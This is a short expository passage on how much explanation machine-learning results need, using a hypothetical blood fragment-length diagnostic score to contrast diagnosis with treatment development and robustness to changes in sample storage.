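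*A new kind of science* (2025) takes the middle position that the most promising approach combines simulations based on physical insight with machine learning's ability to explore problems with very many variables. How much explanation people need depends on what they want to do. If a large trial confirmed the fragment-length score, doctors could use it for diagnosis without knowing why the lengths change. To develop a treatment, they would need to know whether the short fragments have anything to do with what harms the brain. An explanation would also make the diagnostic test safer. A hospital that stored its blood samples differently might get different fragment lengths, and without an explanation its doctors couldn't tell in advance whether the score still worked.
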